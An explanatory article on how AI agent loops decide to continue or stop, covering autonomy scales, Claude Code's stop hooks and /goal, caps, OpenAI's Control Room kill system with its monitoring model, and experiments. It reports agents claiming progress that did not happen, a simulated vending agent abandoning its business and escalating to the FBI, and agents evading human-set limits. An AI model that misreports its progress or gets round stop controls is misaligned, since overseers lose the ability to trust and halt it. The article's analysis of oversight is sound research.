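A developer who wants to limit an agent can therefore make several choices separately. For example, the developer could let the model choose its own delays but have the harness always send the user's exact words. This would avoid idle calls and keep the request the same from one run to the next.

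### From tool to agent

Control over the next call also appears in a more philosophical argument about whether a system is still a tool:

1. A tool acts only when someone calls it.
2. A system that can arrange its own next call doesn't merely wait for someone to call it.
3. Therefore, such a system is not a tool.

One objection is that the model only produces text, so its request has no effect unless a harness makes the call. This agrees with Letta's view that the architecture around the model is still responsible for deciding whether to continue. On this view, the model is a passive tool that runs only when another program calls it.

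A harness that always grants the model's request for another call leaves the decision to the model. The developer writes the rule for continuing once and could have the harness refuse, but under that rule the model's output determines each time whether another call runs.

The reply is convincing for a harness that grants every request, but many harnesses limit them. Claude Code, for example, changes delays that are too short or too long and ends even a self-paced loop after seven days. The developer lets the model choose only within those limits.

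A simpler problem is that the argument would also apply to a backup script that schedules its own next run, and such a script is still a tool. The script's author decided in advance when it would run again, whereas a model can choose a delay in response to a situation nobody anticipated. The second premise is more plausible if it refers to a system that arranges its next call at its own discretion.

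The conclusion also depends on what counts as the system. A model alone runs only when called, even in a self-paced loop. A model together with its harness and timer can act without a new user message, even if the model never requests a call. For this argument, self-paced and timer-driven loops differ only in whether a different output from the model would have changed the next call.

Even then, calling the system "not a tool" doesn't establish how much of an agent it is. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition and assess agents on five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time. Arranging the next call mainly concerns autonomy, and a system could do it well without learning anything from one run to the next.

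### Scales of autonomy

Some researchers have tried to rank systems by how much they control. In Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, control over continuation is the main feature of the second-highest level:

| Level | What the model controls | Example code |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` |
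| Router | Which path the program takes | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what arguments | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` |
| Multi-step agent | Whether the program continues, and what it does next | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` |
| Fully autonomous agent | The creation and running of new code | `create_code(user_request); execute()` |

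At the fourth level, people still decide which functions exist, while the system chooses which to use, when and how. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks increase as people give up more control. Errors can build up over an agent's steps, and a system that writes and runs its own code might get around human-set restrictions. They recommend keeping some human control and not developing fully autonomous agents.

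MemGPT and a basic tool-calling loop belong at the fourth level. A program that calls a model every minute and prints its reply belongs at the lowest, even if it runs for years, because the model has no effect on the next call. The scale therefore distinguishes requested calls from timed ones, but it represents all control over continuation with a single function, `should_continue()`, so a model that can only end its turn and one that can choose the time and text of its next call could both count as multi-step agents.

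The highest level is also hard to apply. Coding agents such as Codex routinely write and run new code, which fits the scale's description. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding agent may have a restricted workspace or need approval for some actions. O'Connor's agents write their own loops but can use only the functions the user provides. The case against full autonomy is based on a review of possible benefits and harms, not on an experiment that compares the levels or isolates the effect of letting the model control continuation.

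Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the user's role instead:

- At level 1, the user is an operator, and the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion.
- At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the work and can take over.
- At level 3, the user is a consultant who gives feedback while the agent leads.
- At level 4, the user is an approver who helps only when the agent can't proceed alone or needs permission.
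- At level 5, the user is an observer whose only control is an emergency off-switch.

They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from an agent's abilities. Their example is an agent that runs continuously in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator. It has high autonomy but little ability to affect the world. If a timer supplied its calculations and the model couldn't affect the loop, it would rank no higher than the third level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale.

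On the user-centered scale, an agent that requests its own next call and one that is called by a timer are equally autonomous if neither involves the user. The scale is useful for measuring how much supervision an agent receives, but it doesn't capture the fact that a timer triggers the next call even when the model is silent.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang also disagree with a complete ban on the highest level. They think careful development of agents at that level may be justified in a closed environment, or where a user's involvement would make the results worse. They propose certificates that state the maximum level at which an agent may operate. Changing an agent's tools can invalidate its certificate, so a developer who added a scheduling tool might need to have the agent reassessed.

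The proposed autonomy test would first run the agent without a user, then add help until it succeeds often enough. This makes the ranking depend on ability again. A developer might design a weak agent to run without a user, but it would receive a lower level if it needed help to pass the test.

Other scales can rank the same agent differently. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 and places its OpenClaw agents below level 3 because they don't reliably recognize when a situation is beyond their competence and hand control to a person. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) ranks chemistry agents by the largest cycle of work they can reliably complete without a required human decision. A cycle with a mandatory approval therefore wouldn't count, even if the model scheduled every call in it.

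*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed agents using autonomy levels based on the user's role, and found that most operate across a range of levels. Copilot, for example, gives the user one role in its ordinary mode and another in autopilot mode.

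## Who decides when the loop ends

Four different powers lie behind the single function `should_continue()` on Mitchell and colleagues' scale:

- *Declaring the task finished* means giving a signal that the harness accepts as the end of the work, such as AutoGPT's `task_complete`.
- *Letting the loop lapse* means ending it by giving no signal at all.
- *Overruling a stop* means causing another model call after the model's output would have ended the loop.
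- *Overruling a continuation* means preventing the next call even though the model requested it.

The model doing the work can end the loop only by declaring the task finished or letting it lapse. Only the user, the harness or a second model can overrule the working model's output.

| Loop | Who can declare the task finished | Who can let the loop lapse | What can overrule a stop | What can overrule a continuation |
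|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | Nobody, because no signal means "finished" | The model, by leaving the heartbeat flag unset | The harness, if the tool call failed | The user or a cap |
| AutoGPT | The model, with `task_complete` | Nobody, because an empty reply leads to another call | The user, in the default mode | The user or the continuous limit |
| Tool-calling loop | The model, by replying without a tool call | The model, with the same kind of reply | Nothing, unless the user adds a checker | The user or a cap |
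| Self-paced `/loop` | The model, with `stop: true` | The model, by giving no signal twice in a row | The harness, once, if the model gave no signal | The user or the seven-day expiry |
| OpenClaw, July heartbeat | The model, only by emptying `HEARTBEAT.md` | Nobody, because the timer continues | The timer, at the next tick | The user, by turning off the timer |
| Ralph loop | Nobody, because the model can end only the current run | Nobody, because the shell starts another run | The shell, every time | The user, by stopping the script |

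The table's rows for MemGPT and the tool-calling loop cover a single turn, and a new trigger can always start another. The other rows cover the whole run or repeated task.

In a tool-calling loop, the harness can't distinguish a model that has finished from one that has mistakenly skipped a step. Claude Code's self-paced loop has a separate signal for finishing, so the harness can accept a deliberate stop immediately and treat the absence of any signal as a possible mistake.

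### The end of a self-paced loop

Suppose the self-paced loop that watches the build starts at 10:00 and waits 270 seconds between wake-ups. At the 10:09 wake-up, the model reports that the build has passed. The model should then end the loop by calling `ScheduleWakeup` with `stop: true`.

If the model mistakenly schedules nothing, the single fallback wake-up described in Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* comes at about 10:29. The loop then ends unless the model renews it.

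For a finished build, the fallback is slightly wasteful because it comes after the five-minute cache has expired and may give the developer the same report twice. But if the build had still been running at 10:09, the developer would have received the result late, and without the fallback would not have received it at all.

If the build hangs, the model may keep scheduling new checks until the loop expires after seven days. With a wake-up every 270 seconds, that allows 2,240 runs. At three calls per run, just rereading a 100,000-token conversation would cost about $148. The expiry limits the loop's age, so a user worried about the bill needs a different cap.

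### What the user's stop reaches

The user can end a self-paced loop early by pressing Esc while it waits for the next run, which clears the pending wake-up. Pressing Esc doesn't affect tasks the user scheduled by asking in plain language, such as "in 45 minutes, check whether the integration tests passed". Those stay in place until someone deletes them.

The user normally deletes a scheduled task by asking Claude, which then calls the `CronDelete` tool, so the user's decision takes effect only after another model call. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON=1` in the program's environment requires no model call, but it disables the whole scheduler, so `/loop` becomes unavailable and existing tasks stop firing.

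Leaving a session doesn't always stop its loops. A user attached to a background session can detach by pressing Ctrl+C twice on an empty prompt. In Anthropic's current version, a self-paced loop still starts its next run on schedule after this. To end the loop, the user has to press Esc before detaching. This is easy to get wrong because Ctrl+C stops most command-line programs, including AutoGPT.

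A self-paced loop stops if the background session's process isn't running when a wake-up comes due, for example after a crash. When the process restarts, the transcript shows a notice that the wake-up won't fire, and the user has to ask Claude to continue.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes cloud routines, which start agents on a schedule or in response to events, without an open session. In its example, a routine starts an agent every hour with instructions not to stop until it has dealt with every bug report it found in that run. Each run ends when the agent meets its goal, but the routine keeps starting new runs until the user turns it off.

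### Checkers that send the model back to work

Some users have the opposite problem, a model that stops before the work is done. Claude Code lets them add a *hook*, a check that the harness runs at a fixed point in the session. A *stop hook* runs whenever the model finishes responding. If the hook blocks the stop, the harness calls the model again and gives it the hook's reason for blocking as guidance.

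The user chooses who judges whether the model may stop. Anthropic describes several options:

- A script can apply an exact rule, such as allowing the stop only if all the tests pass.
- A prompt hook makes one call to a Claude model, which returns a yes-or-no decision based on the data Claude Code sends it.
- An agent hook starts a second agent that can read files and run commands before it decides. It has 60 seconds by default and can use tools for up to 50 rounds.

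Agent hooks are experimental, and Anthropic recommends scripts for production work. A script also returns the same result every time for the same input, which a second model may not do.

A condition that never comes true could keep the model in the loop indefinitely. By July 2025, Anthropic was telling hook authors to prevent this by checking `stop_hook_active`, a field that shows whether a stop hook has already made the model continue. Claude Code now also overrides a stop hook that has blocked the model from stopping eight times in a row with no tool call in between, and users can raise that limit.

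This limit catches a model that keeps repeating that it has finished, but not one that keeps trying, because each tool call resets the count. If a hook requires a test to pass and the test can't pass, the model may keep editing and testing until a spending limit or a person ends the session.

A stop hook in Claude Code can keep the model running when the model tries to stop, but not when a user interrupts it, because Claude Code doesn't run stop hooks after a user interruption.

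#### The /goal command

The `/goal` command is a shortcut for a stop hook that lasts for one session. The user types a condition of up to 4,000 characters, and the model starts working toward it immediately. After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

| Verdict | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
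| Not yet met | Starts another turn and includes the reason as guidance |
| Met | Clears the goal and records it as achieved |
| Impossible | Clears the goal and records it as failed |

Anthropic says this leaves the decision to "a fresh model rather than the one doing the work". But the evaluator can't run commands or read files, so it judges only what appears in the conversation, most of which comes from the working model and its tools. A condition such as "all tests in test/auth pass" works well because the test output appears there. If the working model summarizes a result wrongly and the output itself isn't in the conversation, the evaluator can't catch the mistake.

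The evaluator also doesn't judge quality beyond the stated condition. Osmani (2026), a software engineer, describes it in *Practical Loop Engineering* as checking whether the conversation shows that the work has met the user's "hard rules". He recommends a separate agent to review the work itself and considers a goal such as "keep going until this UI design is good" unsuitable because it doesn't specify who decides what is good.

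A user of `/goal` writes the stop condition and hands off judging whether the work meets it. Anthropic's guide to loops describes this, less exactly, as handing off the stop condition. The working model can no longer declare the task finished, although its output remains the main evidence for the decision.

#### If the condition is never met

A user can limit a goal by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the stop condition. According to the documentation for `/goal`, the working model reports its progress against the clause, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether it has reached the limit. The limit therefore depends on both models keeping count, although the guide calls it a maximum number of turns, which suggests that the harness enforces it. Claude Code also counts the turns it has evaluated, but shows that number to the user as a status report.

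Osmani's example includes two such clauses. The model has to raise a web page's performance score to at least 92, but it must give up if two turns in a row bring no improvement, and stop after ten turns in any case. The clause about improvement can end a hopeless attempt after two turns instead of ten.

Other limits are part of the harness:

- If the model goes several turns in a row without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control to the user, with the goal still set.
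- If the account runs out of credit, the model becomes unavailable, or the conversation no longer fits in the model's input even after summarizing, Claude Code clears the goal.
- If a temporary fault such as an overloaded server interrupts the work, Claude Code retries three times and then pauses.

The user can also end the loop by typing `/goal clear`. Closing the session only suspends the goal, because Claude Code restores it when the user resumes, with the turn count and timer reset to zero.

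The rule about tool use also matters when the model stops for a good reason. Suppose it ends its turn by asking the user to choose between two designs. The condition isn't met, so the evaluator makes it continue. If the model repeats the question without using tools, the question reaches the user after several turns. If it picks a design and carries on, the user may never learn that there was a choice. The evaluator therefore prevents some premature endings but risks overruling a sensible pause. The user keeps the same control over individual actions, since `/goal` leaves the permission settings unchanged and Claude Code still asks before any tool call that needs approval.

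#### Using /goal to watch the build

A goal is a poor way to wait for a build that runs outside Claude Code. The model checks the build, finds it still running and ends its turn. The evaluator decides that the condition isn't met, and another turn starts immediately. If each turn takes ten seconds, the model takes 48 turns during the eight-minute build. The rule about turns without tool use never applies, because the model calls `check_build` in every turn.

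Having the model start a background script to watch the build works better. Claude Code then skips the evaluation while the script is running. If the build hangs, Claude Code starts a check-in after 30 minutes, prompting the model to read the script's output and to fix or stop the work if it is stuck. In an idle interactive session, further check-ins follow an hour later and two hours after that. Claude Code then pauses them until the user sends another prompt. Anthropic added this limit of three in version 2.1.246; before that, idle check-ins could continue indefinitely.

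Nous Research draws a similar distinction in its Hermes Agent, describing the `/goal` command as driven by a judge and the `/loop` command as driven by a timer.

### Limits on what an agent can schedule

A cap ends the loop even if the agent has called for another pass, regardless of the state of the work. AutoGPT's continuous limit ends a run after a fixed number of passes, but an agent that operates for weeks needs a limit that lets it start again later.

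*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that can create its own reminders, appointments and recurring tasks, and change them later. When one of these jobs comes due, it starts a *cycle*, in which the agent processes one input and can make several model calls. By default, the runtime allows 20 autonomous cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour. When the agent reaches either limit, the runtime skips its scheduled jobs until the hourly window rolls over.

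An agent that used 25,000 tokens per cycle would reach both limits at the same time. One that used 100,000 would run out of tokens after five cycles. Together, the limits stop an agent that wakes too often as well as one that does too much each time it wakes.

Skipping jobs can also delay useful work. Suppose a Springdrift agent schedules a build check every minute, and the window opens with the first check. An eight-minute build ends long before the agent has used its 20 cycles, but if the build takes 25 minutes, the runtime will have started skipping checks by the time it ends, and the developer will get the result about 35 minutes late. The agent could avoid this by checking every three minutes, which uses exactly 20 cycles an hour, if it has no other scheduled work.

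The hourly cap never ends the loop. An agent could run 480 cycles and use 12 million tokens every day for as long as the system stays on. The cap limits how much an agent can waste in an hour if a mistake goes unnoticed, but someone still has to decide whether the agent should be running.

Springdrift also limits the specialist agents that do parts of the work. By default, the planner has five turns per task and the coder has ten. Separate code checks for patterns across cycles, such as too many cycles in a short time, and can make the agent sleep or alert the operator.

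Brady ran one agent for 23 days with one operator and presents the results as an illustration of the design. The results don't show that 20 cycles an hour is a good limit for other agents.

### Whether the harness always has the final stop

All these controls work because a model can't call itself. This suggests a reassuring argument:

1. A model runs only when a harness calls it.
2. A harness can refuse to make the next call, whatever the model's last output requested.
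3. Therefore, the harness always has the final stop.

The argument describes the mechanism correctly, but a harness follows rules that people have given it. If no rule applies, it keeps making calls until someone intervenes, and that person has to reach the right program in time.

#### Noticing that the loop should stop

A loop that makes a call every five seconds makes 5,760 calls during an eight-hour night, and a user who is asleep can't stop any of them. Even someone watching may find it hard to tell whether something is wrong. When a user runs `/goal` in Claude Code's non-interactive mode, the default output contains only the final response, so Anthropic warns that a goal with many turns "can look stuck". The user has to choose a more detailed output format to see each message as it arrives.

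Osmani suggests treating it as a sign of trouble when the model has given the same command three times and the result hasn't changed. A program can check for this as easily as a person can. However, an agent repeatedly checking on a build would also trigger the check, because "running" is the correct result until the build ends.

#### Interrupting the current turn

A stop command acts on the harness, while a message has no effect until the harness passes it to the model. If the harness holds messages until the turn ends, a user who types "stop" during a twenty-minute turn may wait most of that time for a response. The model then has to interpret the message correctly and act on it.

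Claude Code's scheduled prompts also wait for the current turn to end, so a user can't rely on one set for 6 p.m. to stop work at that time. If a turn starts at 5:50 and lasts until 7, the model receives the instruction at 7. Pressing Esc at 6 would interrupt the turn.

#### Stopping everything outside the loop

Ending one loop may leave other programs running. In a Ralph loop, if the user closes the coding agent but not the shell script that runs it, the script starts the agent again. A background command started by the model may also keep running after the last model call. A complete stop requires ending every program that can call the model and any work the model has left running.

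#### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI described a central stop system that deals with several of these problems at once. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* says the system can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Its *Control Room* says the system covers every research job that runs a model, including agents that generate data for training and evaluation.

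The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in the job. Depending on the risk, it can raise an alert or pause the job itself.
2. To stop the job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests a model call, the servers that run the model check whether the job still has permission.
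4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the servers refuse the call.

This puts the final stop below the individual harness, so the model doesn't run even if a faulty harness keeps requesting calls. OpenAI can stop the faulty loop before finding and repairing it. A monitor can also pause a job automatically, so the system doesn't depend on a person noticing the problem at night.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check, and OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. An agent that makes a call every five seconds could make about seven more calls in that time. The delay is measured from the decision to intervene, so it doesn't include the time the monitor takes to detect a problem.

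If Control Room fails, or someone shuts it down or tampers with it, the servers refuse all the calls it controls until it is working again. A fault therefore stops legitimate research too, which is a real drawback, but it can't leave the jobs running without a working way to stop them. Springdrift and Claude Code use caps to limit a loop during normal operation; Control Room also requires the supervising system to be available for each call.

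Refusing model calls doesn't by itself end a program that the model has already started. OpenAI therefore also needs to protect the environment where a job runs, and its plan includes training models without internet access. Control Room applies to research jobs. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's public services have a more centralized design and their own procedures for taking a model offline.

#### Requiring the model to accept a stop

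In September, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code for how its models should behave, intended to keep people in control of them (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft requires models to accept shutdown and ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must fail a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules.

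Even if the harness can always refuse the next call, requiring the model to accept a stop matters when the stop passes through the model. A user who types "stop" in the chat, or asks Claude to cancel a scheduled task, depends on the model to carry out the request. A model that accepts the stop can also shut down background commands it started, which the harness may not be able to identify.

The requirement is weaker than a refusal enforced by the servers, because a model can misunderstand an instruction or fail to follow it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of publication, and a revised version is due to guide model development from 2027.

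## What experiments show about models that pace and stop themselves

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested how well models judge when to act and when to stop. Most of these experiments used models older than those in use at the end of 2026.

### Reminders in a simulated week

Psychologists use the term *prospective memory* for remembering to do something at the right moment, such as taking medicine at nine in the evening. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this ability in eight language models by taking each through the same simulated week.

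The week has 80 steps. At each one, the harness gives the model a short scene, such as making breakfast, and a menu of actions. The model picks an everyday activity to move the day along and selects any actions that are due. The menu also contains decoys and tasks that are not due yet. Some tasks depend on the time or on news in one of eleven channels, such as an email inbox or an appointment portal. The model sees a channel's contents only if it requests them.

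Liu and Gabriel varied a periodic reminder, which they call a heartbeat. Some runs had no reminder. In others, the model could turn on a reminder that came every 30 or 60 simulated minutes, or the harness imposed one at a fixed interval. The reminder suggests channels to check but doesn't include their contents. Unlike the heartbeats in MemGPT and OpenClaw, it doesn't cause a model call, because the harness already calls the model at every step.

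The main measure, Set-F1, penalizes both missed tasks and unnecessary actions:

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of due actions the model selected over the week, FP (false positives) is the number of actions it selected that were not due, and FN (false negatives) is the number of due actions it left out. Suppose three actions are due. A model that selects two of them and nothing else scores 4/5, or 80 percent. A model that selects one due action and one decoy scores 2/5, or 40 percent.

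| Reminder | Mean Set-F1 (%) | False positives | Channel queries | Clock-dependent tasks done on time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 199 | 106 | 46.4 |
| Model's choice | 65.1 | 178 | 130 | 54.7 |
| Every 60 minutes | 56.6 | 422 | 172 | 55.2 |
| Every 30 minutes | 57.8 | 489 | 203 | 60.4 |

The counts are totals for all eight models. With a reminder every 30 minutes, the models checked the channels nearly twice as often as with none, and they completed more of the tasks that depended on the clock. But each model selected an average of 61 actions that were not due, compared with 25 without reminders. Liu and Gabriel don't establish why, but the models may have treated a reminder to check as a sign that something needed doing.

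The benefit of letting the model choose is less certain than the table suggests. About three quarters of the total gain comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0 without reminders to 71.9 with the option. The mean for the other seven models rose only from 62.6 to 64.1, and three of them did worse with the option than without it. The lead over imposed reminders depends less on Qwen3-8B, since the other seven models averaged 58.6 with 60-minute reminders and 60.4 with 30-minute reminders, both below their 64.1 with the option.

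A to-do list may help as much. In another setup, the model had no reminders but kept a list of up to five pending tasks, which it rewrote at every step. The mean was 62.8 across all eight models and 65.0 without Qwen3-8B, slightly ahead of the optional reminder. This setup also had the fewest false positives, 134.

Liu and Gabriel don't report how often the models switched the reminder on. A model that never switched it on ran under the same conditions as a model without reminders, apart from a few extra lines of instructions. The results therefore can't show whether the models chose good moments for reminders or benefited from having fewer of them. Each model ran only once in each setup, always on the same week, so chance could explain some of the differences, including Qwen3-8B's large gain.

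The paper's abstract reports a score of 65.1 percent for a GPT-5.4 agent, but this is the mean for all eight models. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 percent with the optional reminder.

### Choosing how long to sleep

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) let models control the wait. Its 100 tasks run on imitation websites. In one, the agent has to tell the user when a stock reaches $500. In 80 of the tasks, the event the agent is watching for happens at a random point within ten minutes. In the other 20 it never happens, and the agent should keep watching until time runs out.

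The agents used an ordinary tool-calling loop with one of two waiting tools. `sleep(time)` blocks for a length of time the model chooses. `wait_for(condition, timeout)` lets the model describe an event to wait for and set a maximum wait. The harness then compares the page's text with an earlier copy about once a second and uses a language model to check whether any new change matches the description.

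The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test. Maldaner and colleagues also stretched the tasks to 40 minutes.

| | `sleep`, 10 minutes | `wait_for`, 10 minutes | `sleep`, 40 minutes | `wait_for`, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 68 | 75 | 56 | 69 |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median delay after the event | 42 seconds | 52 seconds | 39 seconds | 55 seconds |

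Agents with the `sleep` tool often slept only five to ten seconds at a time, or not at all. This made GPT-5.4 respond about ten seconds faster in the shorter tasks, at five times the cost. Claude Code's `ScheduleWakeup` would have raised such delays to 60 seconds. When the tasks were four times as long, the cost with `sleep` also quadrupled, while the cost with `wait_for` roughly doubled.

GPT-5.4 also stopped too early. In the tasks where the event never came, it kept watching to the end in 14 of 20 cases with `sleep` and 19 of 20 with `wait_for`. In one failure, it was supposed to keep watching the chats but ended its run after reporting that it had checked them and found no mention of the user. Most of the failures with `sleep` in the 40-minute version also came from stopping too early.

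Frequent checks may themselves have caused some of the stops, since each check gives the model another opportunity to end the run. If the model had a 2 percent chance of stopping at each check, about a third of its runs would end within 20 checks, but only 11 percent within six. Maldaner and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

In tasks where the agent had to act on the site, such as opening each conversation to look for an attachment, GPT-5.4 did better with `sleep`, completing 60 percent compared with 50 percent with `wait_for`. This may be because `wait_for` monitors only the open page. Two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen 3.5 9B, completed between 46 and 49 percent of all tasks with either tool, though `sleep` cost about twice as much.

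### Letting a small model end the wait

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied much shorter waits in agents that operate a computer through screenshots. After each action, the harness usually pauses for a fixed time, takes a new screenshot and calls the model. The official scripts for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, use pauses ranging from 0 to 10 seconds. If the pause is too short, the model receives a half-loaded page, and if it is too long, the agent sits idle.

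Su and colleagues replaced the fixed pause with a small *watcher* model of 0.8 billion parameters. It reads the screen continuously and answers standard questions, such as whether a page is still loading or a dialog box has appeared. Ordinary code then uses the answers in three ways:

- It calls the agent's model as soon as the screen has settled.
- It cancels a model call in progress if a change on the screen has made its input out of date.
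- It discards an action whose target has moved or disappeared.

The main test used 100 OSWorld tasks, with three runs of each. With the larger of two agent models, the watcher cut the time spent outside that model's calls by 33 percent, from 197 to 133 seconds per task. The calls took most of the time, so the total fell by only 8 percent, from 666 to 615 seconds. The success rate was 68.0 percent with the watcher and 66.3 percent without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. With the smaller agent model, total time fell by 11 percent, again with no clear change in success.

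A simpler rule, calling the model once the pixels stop changing, saved much less. In a separate comparison, the time spent outside the agent's model calls was 180 seconds per task with this rule and 113 with the watcher. Su and colleagues trained the watcher to recognize when a page has paused but is still loading, using recorded screens labeled according to what happened next.

On 49 web tasks where the page keeps changing, the larger agent's success rate was 39.5 percent with a fixed two-second pause and 44.2 percent with the watcher. However, when Su and colleagues rebuilt the same pause in their own harness and ran it separately, that version scored only 33.3 percent. The two fixed-pause results differ by 6.2 points, more than the reported 4.7-point gain, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The smaller agent scored 34.7 percent with or without the watcher.

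The watcher works like OpenClaw's condition watcher but uses a small model instead of a script. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed pause wastes time. The agent's own model never chose a pause, so the experiment doesn't show that it would choose better ones.

### Mistaking activity for progress

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested whether an agent can tell if its work is still improving. They had earlier observed an agent at a consumer web service approve all 57 work cycles it judged over about six weeks, while sign-ups and traffic stayed flat.

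In the experiment, an agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator, which the agent couldn't access, calculated sign-ups from the page's size, the amount of text, the number of steps and whether there was a clear button to click. In each of a run's six cycles, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator approved or rejected it. If the evaluator rejected the change, the harness restored the last approved version.

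Park and Choi compared three evaluators, with three runs for each:

| What approval depended on | Approved changes that brought no improvement | Highest sign-ups reached | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model's review | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The site began with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the count didn't rise in 56 percent of them.

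In one run that relied on the agent's report, the agent described each of the first six changes as an improvement. The first three raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three added a line of social proof, an email field and a customer quote, and sign-ups fell to 91.

The stronger model read the full text of the site, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. It was told to reject changes that lacked evidence and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups. It still approved 40 percent of the changes that brought no improvement and rejected 38 percent of those that increased sign-ups. The text showed that a page had grown longer but not how the simulated visitors would respond.

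Some of the reviewing model's rejections may have been sensible. In one case, the agent removed a step that verified users' email addresses, and the count rose by seven. The reviewing model rejected the change on the grounds that it would only add unverified sign-ups, a concern a real business might well share. Relying on an outside measurement can therefore lead a system to accept bad changes if it measures the wrong thing.

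The zero in the last row was guaranteed because that evaluator approved a change only if the count rose, which also meant that sign-ups in those runs could never fall. In another version, the agent learned whether the evaluator had approved its change but didn't see the count. Sign-ups still reached 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. The benefit seems to have come mainly from blocking harmful changes, although three runs are too few to rule out an effect of the extra information.

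Park and Choi also ran a task with a visible standard. The site had to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The reviewing model approved no useless changes, while half of the changes approved on the agent's own report were useless. This supports giving Claude Code's `/goal` command a condition that its evaluator can check.

The harness always ran six cycles, so the experiment tested the agent's judgments of progress but not its decisions to stop. Those judgments still matter for stop conditions such as Osmani's, under which an agent gives up after two turns without improvement. In the run that went from 104 sign-ups to 91, that rule would have stopped the agent after the fifth cycle if the harness had used the simulator's count, but never if it had used the agent's reports.

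Park and Choi call the study a pilot. It used one agent model, and the effect sizes depend on how they weighted the features in the simulator.

### Missing the end of a task

Stopping too early was the more common problem in the long `sleep` runs, but other agents more often fail to recognize that they have finished. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with six expert annotators to classify failures in seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Not recognizing when to stop made up 12.4 percent of the failures they labeled, and stopping too early made up 6.2 percent.

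These percentages are shares of labeled failures, so they don't show how often a run ends at the wrong time. Another chart in the paper gives different percentages. Which of the two errors is more common probably also depends on the harness. An agent that has to keep calling tools while it waits can end its run by mistake with one reply without a tool call, while agents that answer one another's messages can keep talking after the task is complete.

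*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a paper on agents that investigate technical faults, presents the same percentages, to the decimal place, as results for its own agents, so they shouldn't count as a second measurement. As a remedy, it proposes letting ordinary code detect the end of an investigation and leaving the model to reason about causes.

### Loops that don't accept a stop

Some harnesses continue even when the model has tried to stop. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business. The model orders stock by email, sets prices and calls a tool to move on to the next day. If it replies without a tool call, the harness sends a message to keep it going, much as Copilot's autopilot mode does. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the business can't pay its $2 daily fee for ten days in a row.

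In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the machine before its orders had arrived. It also misread the failure rule and treated ten days without sales as the end of the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then sent a notice that the business was closing.

The simulation had no way to close the business, so the daily fee continued. When the model found the charges, it tried to contact the FBI. It had sent the closure notice at message 245 of 1,076, so more than three quarters of the run came afterward.

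The business had not failed, so a harness that accepted the model's decision to stop would have ended the run for a bad reason. But Backlund and Petersson found that models rarely recovered from this kind of breakdown, so continuing was little use either. Outside a simulation, the harness could have paused the run and alerted a person.

The models also paced themselves badly in less dramatic ways. In some runs, o3-mini kept moving on to the next day for long periods without restocking or contacting suppliers. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such failures and when the model's input filled up, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain them. The models are now old, but the benchmark has a newer version, Vending-Bench 2, which extends the simulation to a full year, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for vending agents.

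Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models no task and ran each one three times for ten cycles. After each cycle, the harness immediately called the model again with its earlier messages and a note the model had written to itself. The model could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't stop the loop or delay the next cycle.

The models filled the time in three ways:

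- In seven runs, the model gave itself a project. One o3 agent designed an algorithm based on ant trails, wrote a program to test it, and then looked for bugs by reasoning through the code, since it had no way to run it.
- In four runs, the model designed experiments on its own behavior, such as predicting its first action in the next cycle.
- In the other seven, it wrote about its own nature in more philosophical terms.

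All the GPT-5 and o3 runs were projects, and all the Claude Opus 4.1 runs were philosophical.

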